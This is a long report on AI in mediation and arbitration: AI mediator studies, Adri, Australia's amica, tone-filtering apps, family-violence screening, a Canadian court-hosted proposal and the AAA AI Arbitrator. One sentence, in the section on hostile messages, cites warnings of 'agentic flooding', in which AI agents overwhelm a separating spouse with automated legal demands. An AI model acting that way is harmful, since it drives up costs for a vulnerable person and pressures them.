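The most important difference from real mediation is that both the AI and the human mediators could see each side's points, which made finding the trades above almost a matter of arithmetic. A real seller might hide how much the review matters, fearing that the buyer will demand more for removing it. People also may not know their own priorities well. When Hale and Gratch asked participants to state their preferences again after the dispute, the new rankings correlated only moderately with the original ones (0.58).

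Preparing privately with an AI before mediation could help people. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a system for this, using a conflict between roommates. Its two studies were small, with 38 and 22 participants, and relied on ratings the participants gave immediately afterwards. The researchers plan to run the system for all parties to a dispute at once, give the resulting reports to a human mediator, and extend it to family disputes.

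A mediator that knows each side's private priorities can reveal them through its proposals. Software could ask for consent first, as human mediators must before disclosing what a party said in a private session, but a model given only both sides' priorities and an instruction to find joint gains has no step for getting consent.

### When does proposing become pressure?

Hale and Gratch noted that AI mediators may lean towards evaluative mediation. Their own mediator did, since it suggested trade-offs after more than a third of the parties' messages.

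The instruction to watch for unreasonable demands may have contributed to the AI mediator's habit of proposing trades, since following it requires some view of what is reasonable. But the human mediators read the same instructions and seldom proposed trades, even though their bonus depended on joint gains. The habit therefore probably comes partly from the model itself, which can write a complete package more easily than a novice can.

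A good argument exists for letting an AI mediator make proposals. Angry people often fail to see a deal that would suit them both, and someone who has never negotiated may not know which terms are possible. Offering that person two packages, with the freedom to refuse both, can widen their choices. Hale and Gratch also told their model to stay neutral and guide the parties to a voluntary agreement. The AI did not produce significantly more settlements than the other conditions, so the experiment shows no sign that it pushed people into agreeing.

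But it was a weak test of pressure. The sellers risked a bonus of a few dollars, and their only alternative to a deal was to walk away with no points. The laptop buyer could instead go to court, which might order a full refund. If the AI keeps proposing packages around $200, the buyer may come to see $200 as normal and $400 as unreasonable. The buyer can still refuse, but self-determination also requires adequate information, and the proposals don't include any about the strength of the claim.

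Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning the same model either to propose terms or only to ask questions. They could then compare the agreements with each side's legal position and ask people a month later whether they regret signing. For now, mediators could reasonably compromise by having the AI ask whether the parties want proposals before it makes any, and remind them of their alternatives each time it makes one.

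### When models play the parties

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models play the disputants too. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentMediation, a system built around 330 real civil disputes that China's Supreme People's Court had published without the mediation dialogue. In the simulation's five stages, the parties receive the background, state their claims, hear the mediator's preliminary proposal, bargain over it for up to five rounds, and accept or reject a final version.

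Chen and colleagues ran more than 14,000 of these mediations. When the parties had no instructions about how to behave, all of them accepted the result in 82% of cases. The rate fell to 29% when one party was told to compete and to 11% when every party was. The disputes were the same throughout, so the settlement rate depended heavily on how the parties behaved. An AI mediator could therefore have a high settlement rate just because the people who use it are cooperative.

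When all the parties were told to accommodate each other, 97% of cases settled, but satisfaction averaged only 53 out of 100. When they were told to collaborate, 99% settled and satisfaction averaged 61. Chen and colleagues called the first pattern surface-level consensus, in which people agree outwardly but remain dissatisfied. AI models played the parties, so the scores are weak evidence about how people feel. They do show that the settlement rate is a poor measure of satisfaction, since it was almost the same for both groups.

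The simulated mediators also had to name the legal provisions behind their proposals. Their usual model, DeepSeek-V3, named about 30% of the provisions that experts had listed, and 36% with a legal search tool. The dialogue was more convincing. On most points, legal experts rated the simulations of 20 disputes as equal to reconstructions that other legal experts had written. The real conversations were not available for comparison.

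Later simulations used harder disputes and found smaller benefits. *ProMediate* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested AI mediators in six group negotiations from Harvard teaching materials. When the parties were competitive, agreement among them rose by 10.65% with a mediator based on research into social cognition and by 7.01% with a generic one.

In *SoCRATES*, Yun, Park and colleagues (2026) built 40 scenarios from real conflicts and kept only those that failed to settle in three attempts without a mediator. The mediator had to infer the parties' priorities from the conversation. Yun and colleagues measured what share of the remaining disagreement each mediator removed. If the parties reach an agreement score of 0.4 on their own and 0.6 with a mediator, the mediator has removed a third of the remaining disagreement.

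The best of the eight models, GPT-5.4-mini, did about that well, closing 34.4% on average. The weakest, Qwen3-30B, closed 15.7%. The models did best in transactional disputes such as sales, averaging 41.3%, and worst in conflicts inside an organization, averaging 16.6%. Family conflict was not among the eight categories. The two commercial models tested were small, low-cost versions, so larger ones may well do better.

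Frequent intervention did not help much. Solar-Pro-3 and Qwen3-30B responded fastest when agreement dropped but had the two lowest overall scores, because their messages changed little. Early messages worked better when the parties were emotional or stubborn, and later ones worked better when there were three parties or a long history to summarize. All eight mediators did worse when both parties were highly reactive, which is when people are most likely to want a mediator.

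An obvious weakness of the evidence from simulations is that DeepSeek-V3.2 played all the parties and also scored the results. The scoring is less of a concern than the role-playing, because the model's scores correlated closely with those of two human experts (0.82). Nobody yet knows whether messages that persuade DeepSeek would also work on an angry seller. Yun and colleagues also measured only whether the parties reached agreement, not whether the terms were fair.

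### Adri and its pilots

Adri, the AI mediator from Dyspute.ai, is already on sale. Most of the public information about it is a vendor's account from the company's founder, Renee Jackson. She told LawNext that it works best for two-party disputes under $25,000. The base price is $299 per mediation.

The first version, launched in March 2025, ran without any human involvement. In Mediation Magazine's *Meet Adri*, Jackson said many early users wanted a human somewhere in the process. The company rebuilt the product and now sells it mainly to mediation providers. A human mediator can follow each case on a dashboard and step in if it stalls. The dashboard shows everything, including private intake chats and each party's confidential comments on the proposals. Users therefore need to know that "confidential" material is hidden from the other party but may be read by a human mediator.

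When a party votes on one of Adri's proposals, the other party can see the vote but not the reasons. Mediators usually keep such votes secret unless both sides accept. Suppose Adri proposes a refund of $250, the laptop buyer accepts and the seller refuses. The seller now knows that the buyer would take $250 and can offer $200. The visible vote therefore puts the party who is more willing to settle at a disadvantage, though Jackson defends it as transparent. Dyspute.ai could prevent this by revealing only whether both sides had accepted.

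According to Jackson, Adri looks for overlap between the parties' goals and does no legal analysis. She has also resisted requests from mediation providers for a score showing how strong a case is, because language models tend to be too optimistic and a party might rely on the result. Her caution makes sense, but it can leave people who don't know their rights unprotected. A tenant who does not know that the law entitles her to her whole deposit may ask for half. A system that looks for overlap could then propose half or less, and both sides would accept without noticing anything wrong.

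Jackson says Adri avoids invented facts because its instructions limit it to the case file. That should reduce the problem, but a model can still misread a file or draw a false conclusion from it. Adri also has instructions to ignore demographic information, but names, writing style and the details of a story can reveal it, so the instructions are not evidence that the bias has gone. Dyspute.ai could test for bias by running the same dispute many times with different names and comparing the proposals.

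Jackson described only one comparison with human mediators, a classroom exercise in which seven groups of her students used a human mediator and seven used an AI mediator on the same facts. She said that many of the students preferred the AI, but she gave no settlement rates or terms. The company's pilot programs were only starting to produce case data when she spoke to Mediation Magazine, and she hoped to have a meaningful amount by the fall of 2026. To be informative, the results would have to include cases in which one side never replied, the settlement terms, and how often a human stepped in.

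Some people will use Adri because of a contract they signed long before any dispute. The company's own release, *Dyspute.ai Launches Adri V2, a 24/7 Asynchronous AI Mediation Platform*, announced that Adri had become the default mediator in the start-up agreements of 9to5 Docs, a legal document supplier, where those agreements provide for dispute resolution. If the mediation fails, the dispute goes directly to arbitration with another company, New Era ADR, so anyone who rejects Adri's proposals knows that a binding decision comes next.

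## AI tools for separating couples

Adri looks for overlap between two people's goals, so it cannot predict what a court would award them. amica, an Australian website for separating couples, tries to make that prediction for property. It suggests a percentage split and lets the couple negotiate from there. The Legal Services Commission of South Australia runs the site for National Legal Aid, which represents the country's eight legal aid commissions. *Increasing Access to Equitable Justice with Amica, South Australia's Government Platform* (Dailey, 2025) puts total federal funding at 5.7 million Australian dollars.

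### From the first question to a suggested split

The amica service is for amicable couples with simple affairs, and its first suitability question is "Are you and your former partner amicable?" Law Handbook SA's *amica* advises against using the service for property if either partner is bankrupt or has an interest in a trust, a company or property overseas. It also advises against using amica for parenting if a child is at considerable risk, if one parent wants to move away with the children, or if a court has already made orders. Barrie's *Should I use Amica for my family law matter* also advises against the service for people whose visa depends on the relationship.

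The Attorney-General's Department's page *amica* lists wanting to split superannuation, Australia's system of retirement savings, as a reason not to use the site. That page is probably out of date, because according to the Law Handbook, couples have been able to split one fund through amica since September 2023.

Gabrielle Canny, who led the project, described the next steps in *Can AI help resolve family law disputes?* (2021). One partner signs up, and amica emails an invitation to the other. Both then enter their assets, debts, earnings, ages and health, how long they were together, what each contributed, and who will look after the children. The software turns the answers into short statements. A sample statement in amica's *Fairly divide up your money and property* is that Sam had personal assets worth $4,000 at the start of the relationship. The other partner can agree, question the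 statement or ask for documents, and the statements they both accept go into the final agreement.

The same page shows a suggested split of $1 million. Sam would receive 55%, and the user, here called Dana, would receive 45%, or $450,000. Dana can accept this and send it to Sam, or propose a different split and give reasons. Once they agree on percentages, they decide who keeps the house and who keeps the car.

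The software also limits how far a couple can depart from its figure, which stops extreme deals but still allows bad ones. Canny wrote that partners who both reject the suggestion and choose a split "20% or more outside" it cannot finalise their agreement through amica. If this means 20 percentage points, Dana could still accept 26%, which is $190,000 less than the software suggested. If it means 20% of her share, she could give up almost $90,000.

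Canny stated that the parenting part of amica involves no AI. Parents mark the children's days and nights on a shared calendar, and the site prompts them to discuss handovers, special occasions, schooling and health care.

### The lawyer's check and the paperwork

Australia's attorney-general, Rowland, says in the release *Low-cost online tool ‘amica’ assists more than 17,000 couples in separation matters* that a lawyer checks every property division amica suggests. In August 2024, Jake Bonnici of the Legal Services Commission told Dudley-Nicholson, in *Why more Aussies are letting AI organise their divorce*, that staff tell both partners within a couple of days if the software is "out by a certain percentage" or if they think it has miscalculated. That delay suggests the couple may already have seen the wrong figure and begun to bargain around it.

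The lawyer can catch a strange result but sees only the facts the couple entered. If Sam leaves out a savings account and Dana doesn't know it exists, the division will look correct. The lawyer also doesn't advise Dana, who may need to hear that $300,000 is a poor offer even though the software permits it. Legal Aid Western Australia's *amica* recommends that people get legal advice before signing anything. The commission could show how much the check achieves by publishing how often lawyers change a figure and by how much.

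For $297, the couple can buy a written property agreement, which is not binding even if both sign it. For $990, amica drafts an application for consent orders, which are binding court orders on terms that both partners accept. The court must be satisfied that the terms are fair before it makes the orders. A parenting agreement costs another $297 and is not binding either, although a court will consider the latest parenting plan if the parents go to court. People on low incomes can get reduced fees.

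The Law Handbook warns that using amica does not count towards a section 60I certificate, which parents usually need to show that they attempted family dispute resolution before they ask a court for parenting orders. Couples who use amica but fail to agree on parenting would have to start again with a human practitioner to get the certificate.

### Matters started and agreements completed

Rowland's figure of more than 17,000 refers to "separation matters" that amica has supported. Earlier, more detailed counts show that far fewer couples have ended up with a document.

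| Period | Matters started or assisted | Property agreements | Parenting agreements and plans | Consent order documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six months, from June 2020 | Almost 2,000 | Over 220 | Over 120 | 75 |
| June 2020 to July 2025 | 15,000 | Over 600 | 670 | Over 700 |

The first row comes from Canny and the second from the Legal Services Commission of South Australia's *amica secures funding to continue growth* (2025). The documents in the second row total about 1,970, so at most about 13% of matters led to a document, and fewer if any couple bought more than one. The consent orders are drafts that amica created, so the count does not show how many a court approved.

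Some couples who leave without a document will have used the suggested split to settle privately and saved the fee, so leaving without one is not necessarily a failure. Others will have gone to a lawyer, got back together, or received no reply to the invitation. The published figures do not separate these groups.

More than a third of the property agreements date from the first six months. The dispute resolution function was free until the end of 2020, as Legal Futures reported at the launch, so the later fees may have put people off. Some couples may have skipped the agreement and gone straight to consent orders. The counts are too inconsistent to confirm either explanation. Dudley-Nicholson reported 10,200 matters in August 2024, but Dailey reported only 9,000 registered matters six months later.

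The savings claims also call for caution. Dudley-Nicholson reported an estimated saving of more than $80 million in legal and court fees. amica's *Simplifying the separation process* bases its savings figure on $20,000 per person, and at that rate $80 million equals 4,000 people. But amica accepts only couples who get along and have simple finances, and many of them would not have spent $20,000 each on lawyers.

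### How the software arrives at 45%

The Attorney-General's Department says the tool uses the couple's circumstances, the agreements that similar couples reach, and the way courts generally handle such disputes. Rowland added that it draws on 1,300 family law scenarios informed by authoritative court cases and tested by experienced legal aid lawyers. MD Law's *How online dispute resolution can help you sort out family law issues* describes a machine-learning algorithm developed from data supplied by legal aid lawyers. In other words, the software learned from examples how much weight to give each fact, and it applies those weights to a new couple. Bonnici distinguished the tool from generative AI, such as chatbots that compose answers.

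None of these accounts gives the weights, the exact method, the average error or which input counts most when they conflict. Suppose courts would usually give someone in Dana's position 55%, but people like her usually settle for 45% because they cannot afford to go to court. A tool that learns from settlements would then present the result of their weak position as a fair share. This could be a serious flaw, and the operators could check for it by comparing the tool's suggestions with court decisions alone.

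Long before amica, in the early 1990s, Andrew Stranieri and John Zeleznikow began work at La Trobe University in Melbourne on Split-Up, a system that predicted how an Australian judge would divide a couple's property. Zeleznikow (2023), in *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning*, recalls that the team had access to 400 cases from the Family Court's Melbourne registry, but only 103 concerned property alone. Three people read those judgments and recorded up to 94 facts about each. The team used neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting numerical weights, to model how judges had balanced the facts, and hand-written rules for other parts of the reasoning.

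The team used ordinary cases instead of famous precedents because it wanted to learn what judges usually do. But 103 cases are very few for 94 facts, and in such a small sample coincidences can easily look like patterns. Couples who reach a judgment also differ from those who settle. And the team lost important information by leaving out cases that involved children, since experts had told it that child welfare strongly influences property decisions.

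Split-Up users could ask for the facts behind a conclusion, the reason those facts supported it, and the statute or precedent behind that reason. However, the system built these explanations separately from the calculation, so an explanation could be legally sound without describing how the network had reached its number. The same problem could arise today if a language model wrote the reasons for a split that another program had calculated.

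A fair test of amica would compare its suggestions with the judgments in decided cases that its developers had not used, and report the differences separately for women and men. Researchers could test whether agreements last by asking couples a year or two later whether they had transferred the property and whether either had gone back to court. Relationships Australia (2017) designed a study of this kind for human family mediation, with surveys at several points in time. The official accounts of amica contain no results from either test. *Online Family Dispute Resolution*, a systematic review, found preliminary support for online family services in general but called for more rigorous research.

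### Adieu and its 37 users

Adieu, another Australian service, did more to find out what a couple owned. Its chatbot, Lumi, helped couples reach financial and parenting agreements and could refer them to mediators, counsellors, lawyers or financial advisers. A disclosure tool used AI to analyse both partners' financial records. If Sam's savings account appeared in those records, Dana would not have to rely on him to mention it, but a tool like this cannot find an account if nobody supplies its records.

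Bin Li and Tania Sourdin evaluated Adieu by reviewing research, interviewing professionals and surveying 37 users. About 28 of the users (76%) reported no emotional distress, and most of the others attributed their distress to their existing circumstances. SBS reported their findings during the pandemic in *How people are using artificial intelligence to help sort out their divorce*.

The survey suggests that many people can tolerate using such a chatbot, but it had no comparison group, so the result may reflect who chose Adieu more than what Adieu did. Even with a random sample of 37, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 87%. Sourdin also received funding from Adieu while completing an evaluation that the article called independent. Above all, a person can feel calm while signing a bad agreement, and the published findings do not cover the agreements' terms.

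### Apps that filter hostile messages

amica also has software that checks the tone of messages between partners. Canny explained that it stops an inappropriate comment from reaching the former partner and tells the writer that the language is not acceptable. Co-parenting apps, which separated parents use for schedules and messages long after the property is settled, offer similar help. OurFamilyWizard's ToneMeter, for example, flags emotionally charged wording before a parent sends it, and some newer tools suggest a calmer version.

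A tool that warns about hostile wording is probably useful for two tired parents arguing about a late pickup. One of them might write "you're useless, as always", see the warning, and instead ask the other to call next time. This may spare their child another week of hostility.

A tool that rewrites hostile messages can do harm when a parent is making threats. Suppose Sam writes to Dana, "Take the kids to your mother's again and you'll regret it." The tool might change this to "I'd prefer the children to stay home this weekend." Dana would then miss a warning about her safety, and a court might never see the threat. An app could avoid this by keeping the original and letting the recipient or her lawyer see it. Flagging a message and letting the writer decide whether to change it also preserves more evidence than blocking or rewriting it.

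Tone is a poor guide to danger. "I drove past last night, you were up late" contains no rude words, but it could terrify someone whose former partner has followed her before. A tone filter also doesn't limit volume, so it could let through any number of polite legal demands. Law360 Canada's *AI-powered divorce* warns of "agentic flooding", in which AI systems overwhelm a separating spouse with automated legal demands and drive up legal fees.

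### Screening for violence and control

amica's *Common questions* tells anyone who thinks they might be experiencing family violence not to use amica. But the person has to recognise the violence and feel safe enough to act on that advice.

Many people who have experienced family violence do not call it violence, although amica's *Family violence help* counts both financial control and physical harm as family violence. Someone who has learned over ten years never to disagree with a partner may honestly answer that the relationship is amicable.

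A trained mediator asks about specific behaviour. ANMF Victoria's *Am I experiencing family violence?*, a self-check quiz from a nurses' and midwives' union, includes helpful questions, such as whether people are afraid to disagree with their partner, and whether the partner has insisted on reading their messages or controlled how much money they have. A mediator can follow up by asking what happened the last time the person said no, or what the other parent would do if the talks failed.

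The mediator sees each person alone because an honest answer can be dangerous if the other partner hears it. Someone filling in a form at home may have that partner in the next room or reading the same phone. amica asks users to confirm their identity by text message and email, which Canny described as protection against impersonation or coercion. This check can stop someone from logging in as their partner if they don't have the partner's phone, but it can't detect whether they are sitting next to that partner.

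A victim may also accept bad terms for sensible reasons. In *Are you a woman experiencing family violence in her relationship*, the law firm FGD says it often sees victims agree to much less money than they are entitled to, or to arrangements for their children that make them uncomfortable. Some are afraid, and others cannot face long negotiations with a former partner. A victim may decide that ending the contact is worth giving up $100,000. Software that records only her click on "accept" would count this as a successful agreement.

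Violence is also too common in family law cases to treat as an exception. National Legal Aid cites court statistics showing a risk of domestic or family violence in 86% of family law cases that receive legal aid grants. The share is presumably much lower among couples who choose amica, but it would be unsafe to assume it is close to zero.

A screening tool has two error rates, the share of victims it misses and the share of other people it wrongly flags. Canny, Rowland and Dudley-Nicholson give neither for amica. A hypothetical example shows why disclosure matters. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 couples include a controlling partner, and that a questionnaire identifies 70% of victims who answer honestly. If all 200 victims answer honestly, it identifies 140 and misses 60. If only half do, and the rest deny everything, it identifies 70 and misses 130. Better questions might raise the 70%, but they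 would help little if frightened victims still denied the abuse.

A language model could look beyond the answers and might detect that one partner always apologises, asks permission to spend money or drops a request as soon as the other objects. But patient people also apologise, and some couples have always shared money informally. To measure how well a model distinguishes these cases, researchers would need real messages from couples whom trained interviewers had assessed independently. A test on invented stories would be much easier, because their writers tend to put the clues in the text. Until such results exist for a particular tool, its operators can reasonably bring in a human when the model gives a warning, but they should not treat a lack of warning as proof of safety.

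amica offers people in this position a separate tool, amica one, which does not contact the former partner. The user needs only a postcode and 15 to 30 minutes, according to amica (2023), and enters an estimate of the partner's finances. The Legal Services Commission reported in July 2025 that over 11,000 people had received a suggested division this way and that victims of violence particularly valued it. The tool can show someone privately that she may be entitled to far more than her partner has told her.

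The estimate from amica is least reliable for people whose partners controlled the money. If Dana knows about $500,000 of property but not about another $200,000 that Sam has, a 50% share looks like $250,000 when it should be $350,000. A court can also take the economic effect of violence into account when it divides property, but amica's published examples of the factors its AI considers do not mention violence. A victim could therefore receive a suggestion that is too low even if all her figures are right.

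Some mediation services run by people adapt to cases involving violence instead of excluding them. Since 2013, Relationships Australia Victoria has worked with community legal centres to give separating couples lawyers during mediation, including couples with a history of violence or unequal bargaining power. Its *Supporting separating couples with complex needs through legally-assisted family dispute resolution* (2025) reports consistently high rates of agreement. Agreement does not prove that the terms were safe, but unlike a questionnaire, a lawyer can object to terms on the weaker party's behalf.

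### Who speaks for the child?

Two parents can agree on a plan that suits them both and still makes their child miserable. Suppose they alternate weeks because it fits their shifts, and one of them lives 90 minutes from the school. The time is split evenly and neither parent has a reason to complain, but every other week the child travels 90 minutes each way to school.

Australian courts must consider each child's best interests, and where there are safety concerns, they can appoint an Independent Children's Lawyer to represent those interests. Usually no such lawyer reads the parenting plans made on amica. The lawyer's check that Rowland described covers property divisions, as do the consent orders that amica drafts. A bad parenting plan could therefore go through amica without any professional looking at it.

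Keeping AI out of the parenting part avoids the danger of software telling parents how many nights a child should spend with each of them, but it leaves the children's interests to the parents' judgement. Li and Sourdin raised the concern that AI tools may reflect only the parents' interests. Bell, in *Family Law, Access to Justice, and Automation*, argued that technology may not be an appropriate substitute for human family lawyers in cases involving children or vulnerable people. The site could improve modestly by asking how the plan affects the child's travel, sleep and friendships, and sending plans with worrying answers to a family practitioner.

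Legal Futures' *From dispute resolution to listing* (2025) reported that the Ministry of Justice was developing an AI chatbot to help people in England resolve disputes over child arrangements without going to court.

### A Canadian plan to make AI mediation the default

In August 2026, Jason Ward proposed a much larger role for AI in *The case for court-hosted AI family mediation in Canada*, published in National Magazine. Canada's civil courts had more than 278,500 active family cases in the previous year, and by some counts as many as 80% of the people in them had no lawyer. Ward argues that most of these families could settle if they had structure, time and reliable information, and that the main shortage is of neutral people to help them.

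Under the plan, legislation would make AI mediation a step in every family proceeding, except that urgent cases would go straight to a judge. Each spouse would complete a sworn intake and safety screening alone. The system would record what they already agree on, state the law on each remaining issue, and give both the same estimate of what a court would do. It could also propose terms and draft the agreement. A human supervisor would watch for problems, and either spouse could have a lawyer review the proposals. If the talks failed, a judge would receive a record of the agreed and disputed issues and could decide without a hearing.

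Many family mediators want something far more limited. In AFCC Ontario's *Let People Lead and Let AI Assist* (July 2025), Mary-Anne Popescu of the Ontario Association for Family Mediation accepts AI for intake, scheduling, summaries and first drafts but opposes letting it replace the mediator. In *Recommendations for ethical, effective AI use in family law online dispute resolution*, Carlson (2025) also wants AI to assist human judgement, with different tools for different disputes and a right to human review. Both wrote before Ward, so neither was responding to this plan, but their arguments overlap at several points.

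Popescu and Ward differ most clearly over screening. Popescu argues that survivors often disclose danger only after someone has patiently earned their trust, and that software cannot detect the hesitation when someone says "I'm fine". Ward concedes that experienced professionals miss coercive control and that no checklist reliably catches it. The plan uses structured screening for visible danger, leaves subtler signs to the human supervisor, and stops the mediation whenever a party raises a safety concern.

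Ward is right that software would ask every question every time, which busy mediators may not, but a fixed questionnaire can also miss the same people every time. The promise to stop the session also depends on disclosure, and stopping could expose the person who disclosed. If the session ends minutes after Dana's private intake, Sam can guess why. To avoid this, the court would need to move cases to a human for many reasons and give both parties the same neutral message.

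The need for supervisors brings back the shortage Ward wants to solve. If one person could properly supervise 500 cases a year, covering 278,500 cases would take 557 supervisors. That may be much cheaper than providing a mediator for every couple, but a supervisor who looks at hundreds of transcripts will not build the kind of trust Popescu describes.

Popescu warns that clients already arrive with polished parenting plans from ChatGPT that contain outdated law. To address this kind of problem, Ward proposes a system that retrieves its answers from a closed collection of verified statutes, guidelines and decisions and cites a source for every claim. This should greatly reduce invented cases, but the system could still misread a real case or apply it to a family whose facts differ in an important way. Both recognise that past outcomes may be biased, and Ward would require public audits broken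 down by gender, income and region.

Ward's best argument is that many families will wait months for a mediator or never get one, and that some already ask consumer chatbots with no safeguards. Popescu's careful mediator is still better than a chatbot for a frightened parent. Jim Williams, a retired judge of the Supreme Court of Nova Scotia, takes a middle position in *Online Dispute Resolution, AI, and Access to Family Law Justice*. Williams supports platforms like amica as an additional option, with human help where people need it and legal advice before they finalise an agreement.

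Making the step compulsory is much harder to justify on present evidence. The published figures show only that thousands of people have tried amica, although Ward calls the technology behind it "proven, but partial". The figures also come from couples who chose to take part and considered themselves amicable, whereas a compulsory system would include couples who did not. A voluntary pilot in British Columbia, where Ward suggests starting, could test whether the results carry over. Evaluators would need to interview a sample of users privately about violence, regardless of how they answered the screening questions, and follow their agreements for at least a year.

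Funding could still determine whether these services survive. Ward writes that a Dutch system produced sound, court-ready agreements but closed when it had to fund itself. Legal Futures reported poor take-up before the Dutch scaled it back in 2017. Both explanations may be true, since a service that depends on fees needs enough paying couples. Ward wants the Canadian service to be free to couples and funded by savings in court time. That would remove the fee as an obstacle, but the savings would come only if the agreements lasted.

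## AI that predicts or drafts the decision

Under Ward's plan, couples could refuse the software's proposals and go to a judge. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that runs private arbitrations, gives software a larger role. Its AI Arbitrator drafts the award, which becomes binding once a human arbitrator signs it, unless the parties have chosen the non-binding version.

### From opt-in to award

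Suppose a roofer claims $40,000 that a building contractor withheld because the new roof leaked. Their contract requires the contractor to report defects in writing within ten days.

Both parties must agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator, either in advance or after the dispute has begun, as the law firm Quinn Emanuel explains in *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). If either party declines, the case follows the Association's ordinary procedure. The platform takes only claims for money. Binding arbitration is not available in California, according to the Association's *Release Notes*. The Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the stages a case goes through after both parties opt in.

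| Stage | What happens | Who can correct the software |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | Each side files a position statement, evidence and legal authorities | – |
| Check of the submissions | The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law | The parties |
| Case overview | The software sets out both positions, the key issues and a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator sees their comments |
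| Issue analysis | The software summarises and then analyses each key issue | The arbitrator |
| Draft award | The software proposes a result with reasons | The arbitrator |
| Final award | The arbitrator revises the draft, signs it and issues it | – |

The parties never see the issue analysis or the draft award. The roofer can correct a wrong invoice date in the software's summary. But if the contractor reported the leak on day 12 and the analysis treats this as in time because it counts working days, the roofer has no chance to object.

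Human arbitrators don't usually show the parties their drafts either. Quinn Emanuel considers the procedure perhaps more transparent than an ordinary arbitration, because the parties can check the case summary. That is an advantage, but their review ends before the software applies the contract to the facts. An arbitrator who reviews the software's analysis also has to find the doubtful steps, which they would remember if they had written it themselves. The Association could let both sides check the facts in the issue analysis without revealing the proposed result.

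### What the software learned from

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) trained its AI arbitrator on more than 1,500 of its construction awards and refined it with examples labelled by experts, according to *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution* (2025). QuantumBlack, the AI arm of McKinsey, helped build it. In the association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*, its chief operating officer, Frank Rossi, said the association handles thousands of construction cases a year, hundreds of which are decided on documents alone. The developers could therefore use briefs and arguments as well as awards.

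The briefs matter because an arbitrator writes the award after reaching a decision, so the award explains the evidence behind the result and may leave out the rest. A system trained only on awards would learn how arbitrators justify a decision, but much less about how they find the one important message in a messy file. It would also reproduce their habits, so if arbitrators have tended to excuse late notice of defects, its output will probably follow that pattern, whatever the contract says.

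Before launch, the Association compared the system's results with completed cases. Diana Didia, the Association's chief technology officer, called the benchmark "human parity" in the slides *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026). This is a sensible standard, but applying it requires knowing how often two human arbitrators reach the same result on the same file, which the slides do not report. A system that matches the original award in 80 cases out of 100 has reached parity if human arbitrators agree in 80, but is well short of it if they agree in 95. As with amica, the test would also need cases that the developers had not used.

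### The launch and the savings

The AI Arbitrator opened on 3 November 2025 for two-party construction disputes decided without a hearing, according to the Association's release *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Quinn Emanuel still described it as limited to construction in May 2026, but the Association has since opened it to commercial cases.

By March 2026 it had not produced an award, which Quinn Emanuel attributed partly to the need for both sides to consent. Around the launch, Rossi had said he did not know that anybody wanted to be the first user.

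The Association advertises cost savings of 35–45% and a resolution 20–25% faster than in ordinary documents-only cases. It now attributes such figures to "early results". But *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*, published three weeks before the launch, gave the same 20–25% and cost savings of "35% or greater", and attributed them to "early testing". The figures therefore began as test results and were a forecast for real cases.

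The Association has also given the saving in days, but those figures do not match the advertised 25%. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the Association said a case could take 30–45 days instead of 60–75, a cut of 40–50%. The only way to get 25% from those numbers is to compare the fastest ordinary case (60 days) with the slowest AI case (45 days). Once there are enough awards, the Association could measure the saving properly, but it would have to compare similar disputes, because two companies that can agree on an AI arbitrator may be easier to deal with anyway.

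### A forecast from one side's papers

The Resolution Simulator uses the same reasoning as the AI Arbitrator but needs only one party. The user uploads a case, comments on the software's account of it and receives a non-binding simulated decision. The American Arbitration Association (2026) announced it on 4 March for construction disputes, as a way to plan a negotiation or decide whether to bring a claim. The law firm Dechert expected it to be available in June, for commercial disputes as well.

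If the roofer tries the simulator, it receives the contract, the invoices and some photographs of a tidy roof, but not the contractor's repair bills or the message about the leak. The roofer may leave these out honestly, having never seen the bills and having forgotten the message. In a real arbitration, the contractor would supply both and object to a slanted summary, but in the simulator only the roofer corrects the summary.

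A settlement can be harder to reach when each side runs its own simulation. If arbitration costs each side $4,000 and the roofer's simulation predicts an award of $35,000, the roofer will not settle for less than $31,000. If the contractor's simulation, run on different documents, predicts an award of only $5,000, the contractor will pay at most $9,000, so they cannot agree on an amount. With a shared forecast of $20,000, both would expect to do better by settling for any amount between $16,000 and $24,000 than by going to arbitration.

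A careful user would run the simulator again with the strongest case they can write for the other side. If one late message changes the result from $35,000 to $5,000, the roofer has learned what the dispute depends on, which is more useful than either figure.

### Twelve settlements within 10%

A mediator has reported that a model's figure came within 10% of the actual settlement in all 12 disputes tested. The mediator had already refined the prompts several times, and how much the result means depends heavily on which cases were used to do so. If they were the same 12, the result shows only that the prompt fits those disputes. A better test would be to fix the prompt and then try it on new disputes. Even if all 12 were new, the sample is so small that the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 74%.

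How much information the model had also matters. If one side's last demand was $110,000 and the other's last offer was $95,000, almost any guess in between will be within 10% of the settlement. A fair comparison would therefore include the midpoint between the last offers as a baseline. In the lease dispute described earlier, the midpoint between the two sides' positions was 24% above the settlement. ChatGPT's secret figure was 2% off, although the prospect of being bound by it may have affected where the two sides settled.

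A predicted settlement is also an odd basis for a neutral's decision because, like the agreements that amica draws on, a settlement may reflect one side's weak bargaining position. A model that predicts settlements accurately would be useful to a negotiator, but an arbitrator who used its figure could award people less because they were desperate to settle.

### DRAssist and 455 decided cases

Decided cases make a better test because somebody has ruled on the merits. In *DRAssist*, Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025) built a system to help a judge or arbitrator. They tested it on 104 claims against car insurers that had reached India's national consumer commission and 351 cases in which a trademark owner tried to take over a web address someone else had registered. They used three small models from 2024: Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini.

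The models had to name the stronger party and, in two of the three versions of the prompt, accept or reject each demand. In the most elaborate version, they first rated every argument as strong or weak. The table compares the models' best accuracy with the accuracy of always giving the most common answer.

| Task | Most common answer | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance: who wins | 66% | 80% |
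| Car insurance: each demand | 60% | 63% |
| Web addresses: who wins | 67% | 73% |
| Web addresses: each demand | 58% | 63% |

The 80% came from a majority vote of the three models after they had rated the arguments. It was the highest of 12 scores on the same 104 cases, so some of the lead is probably luck. The models barely beat the simple rule on individual demands, which an award has to settle.

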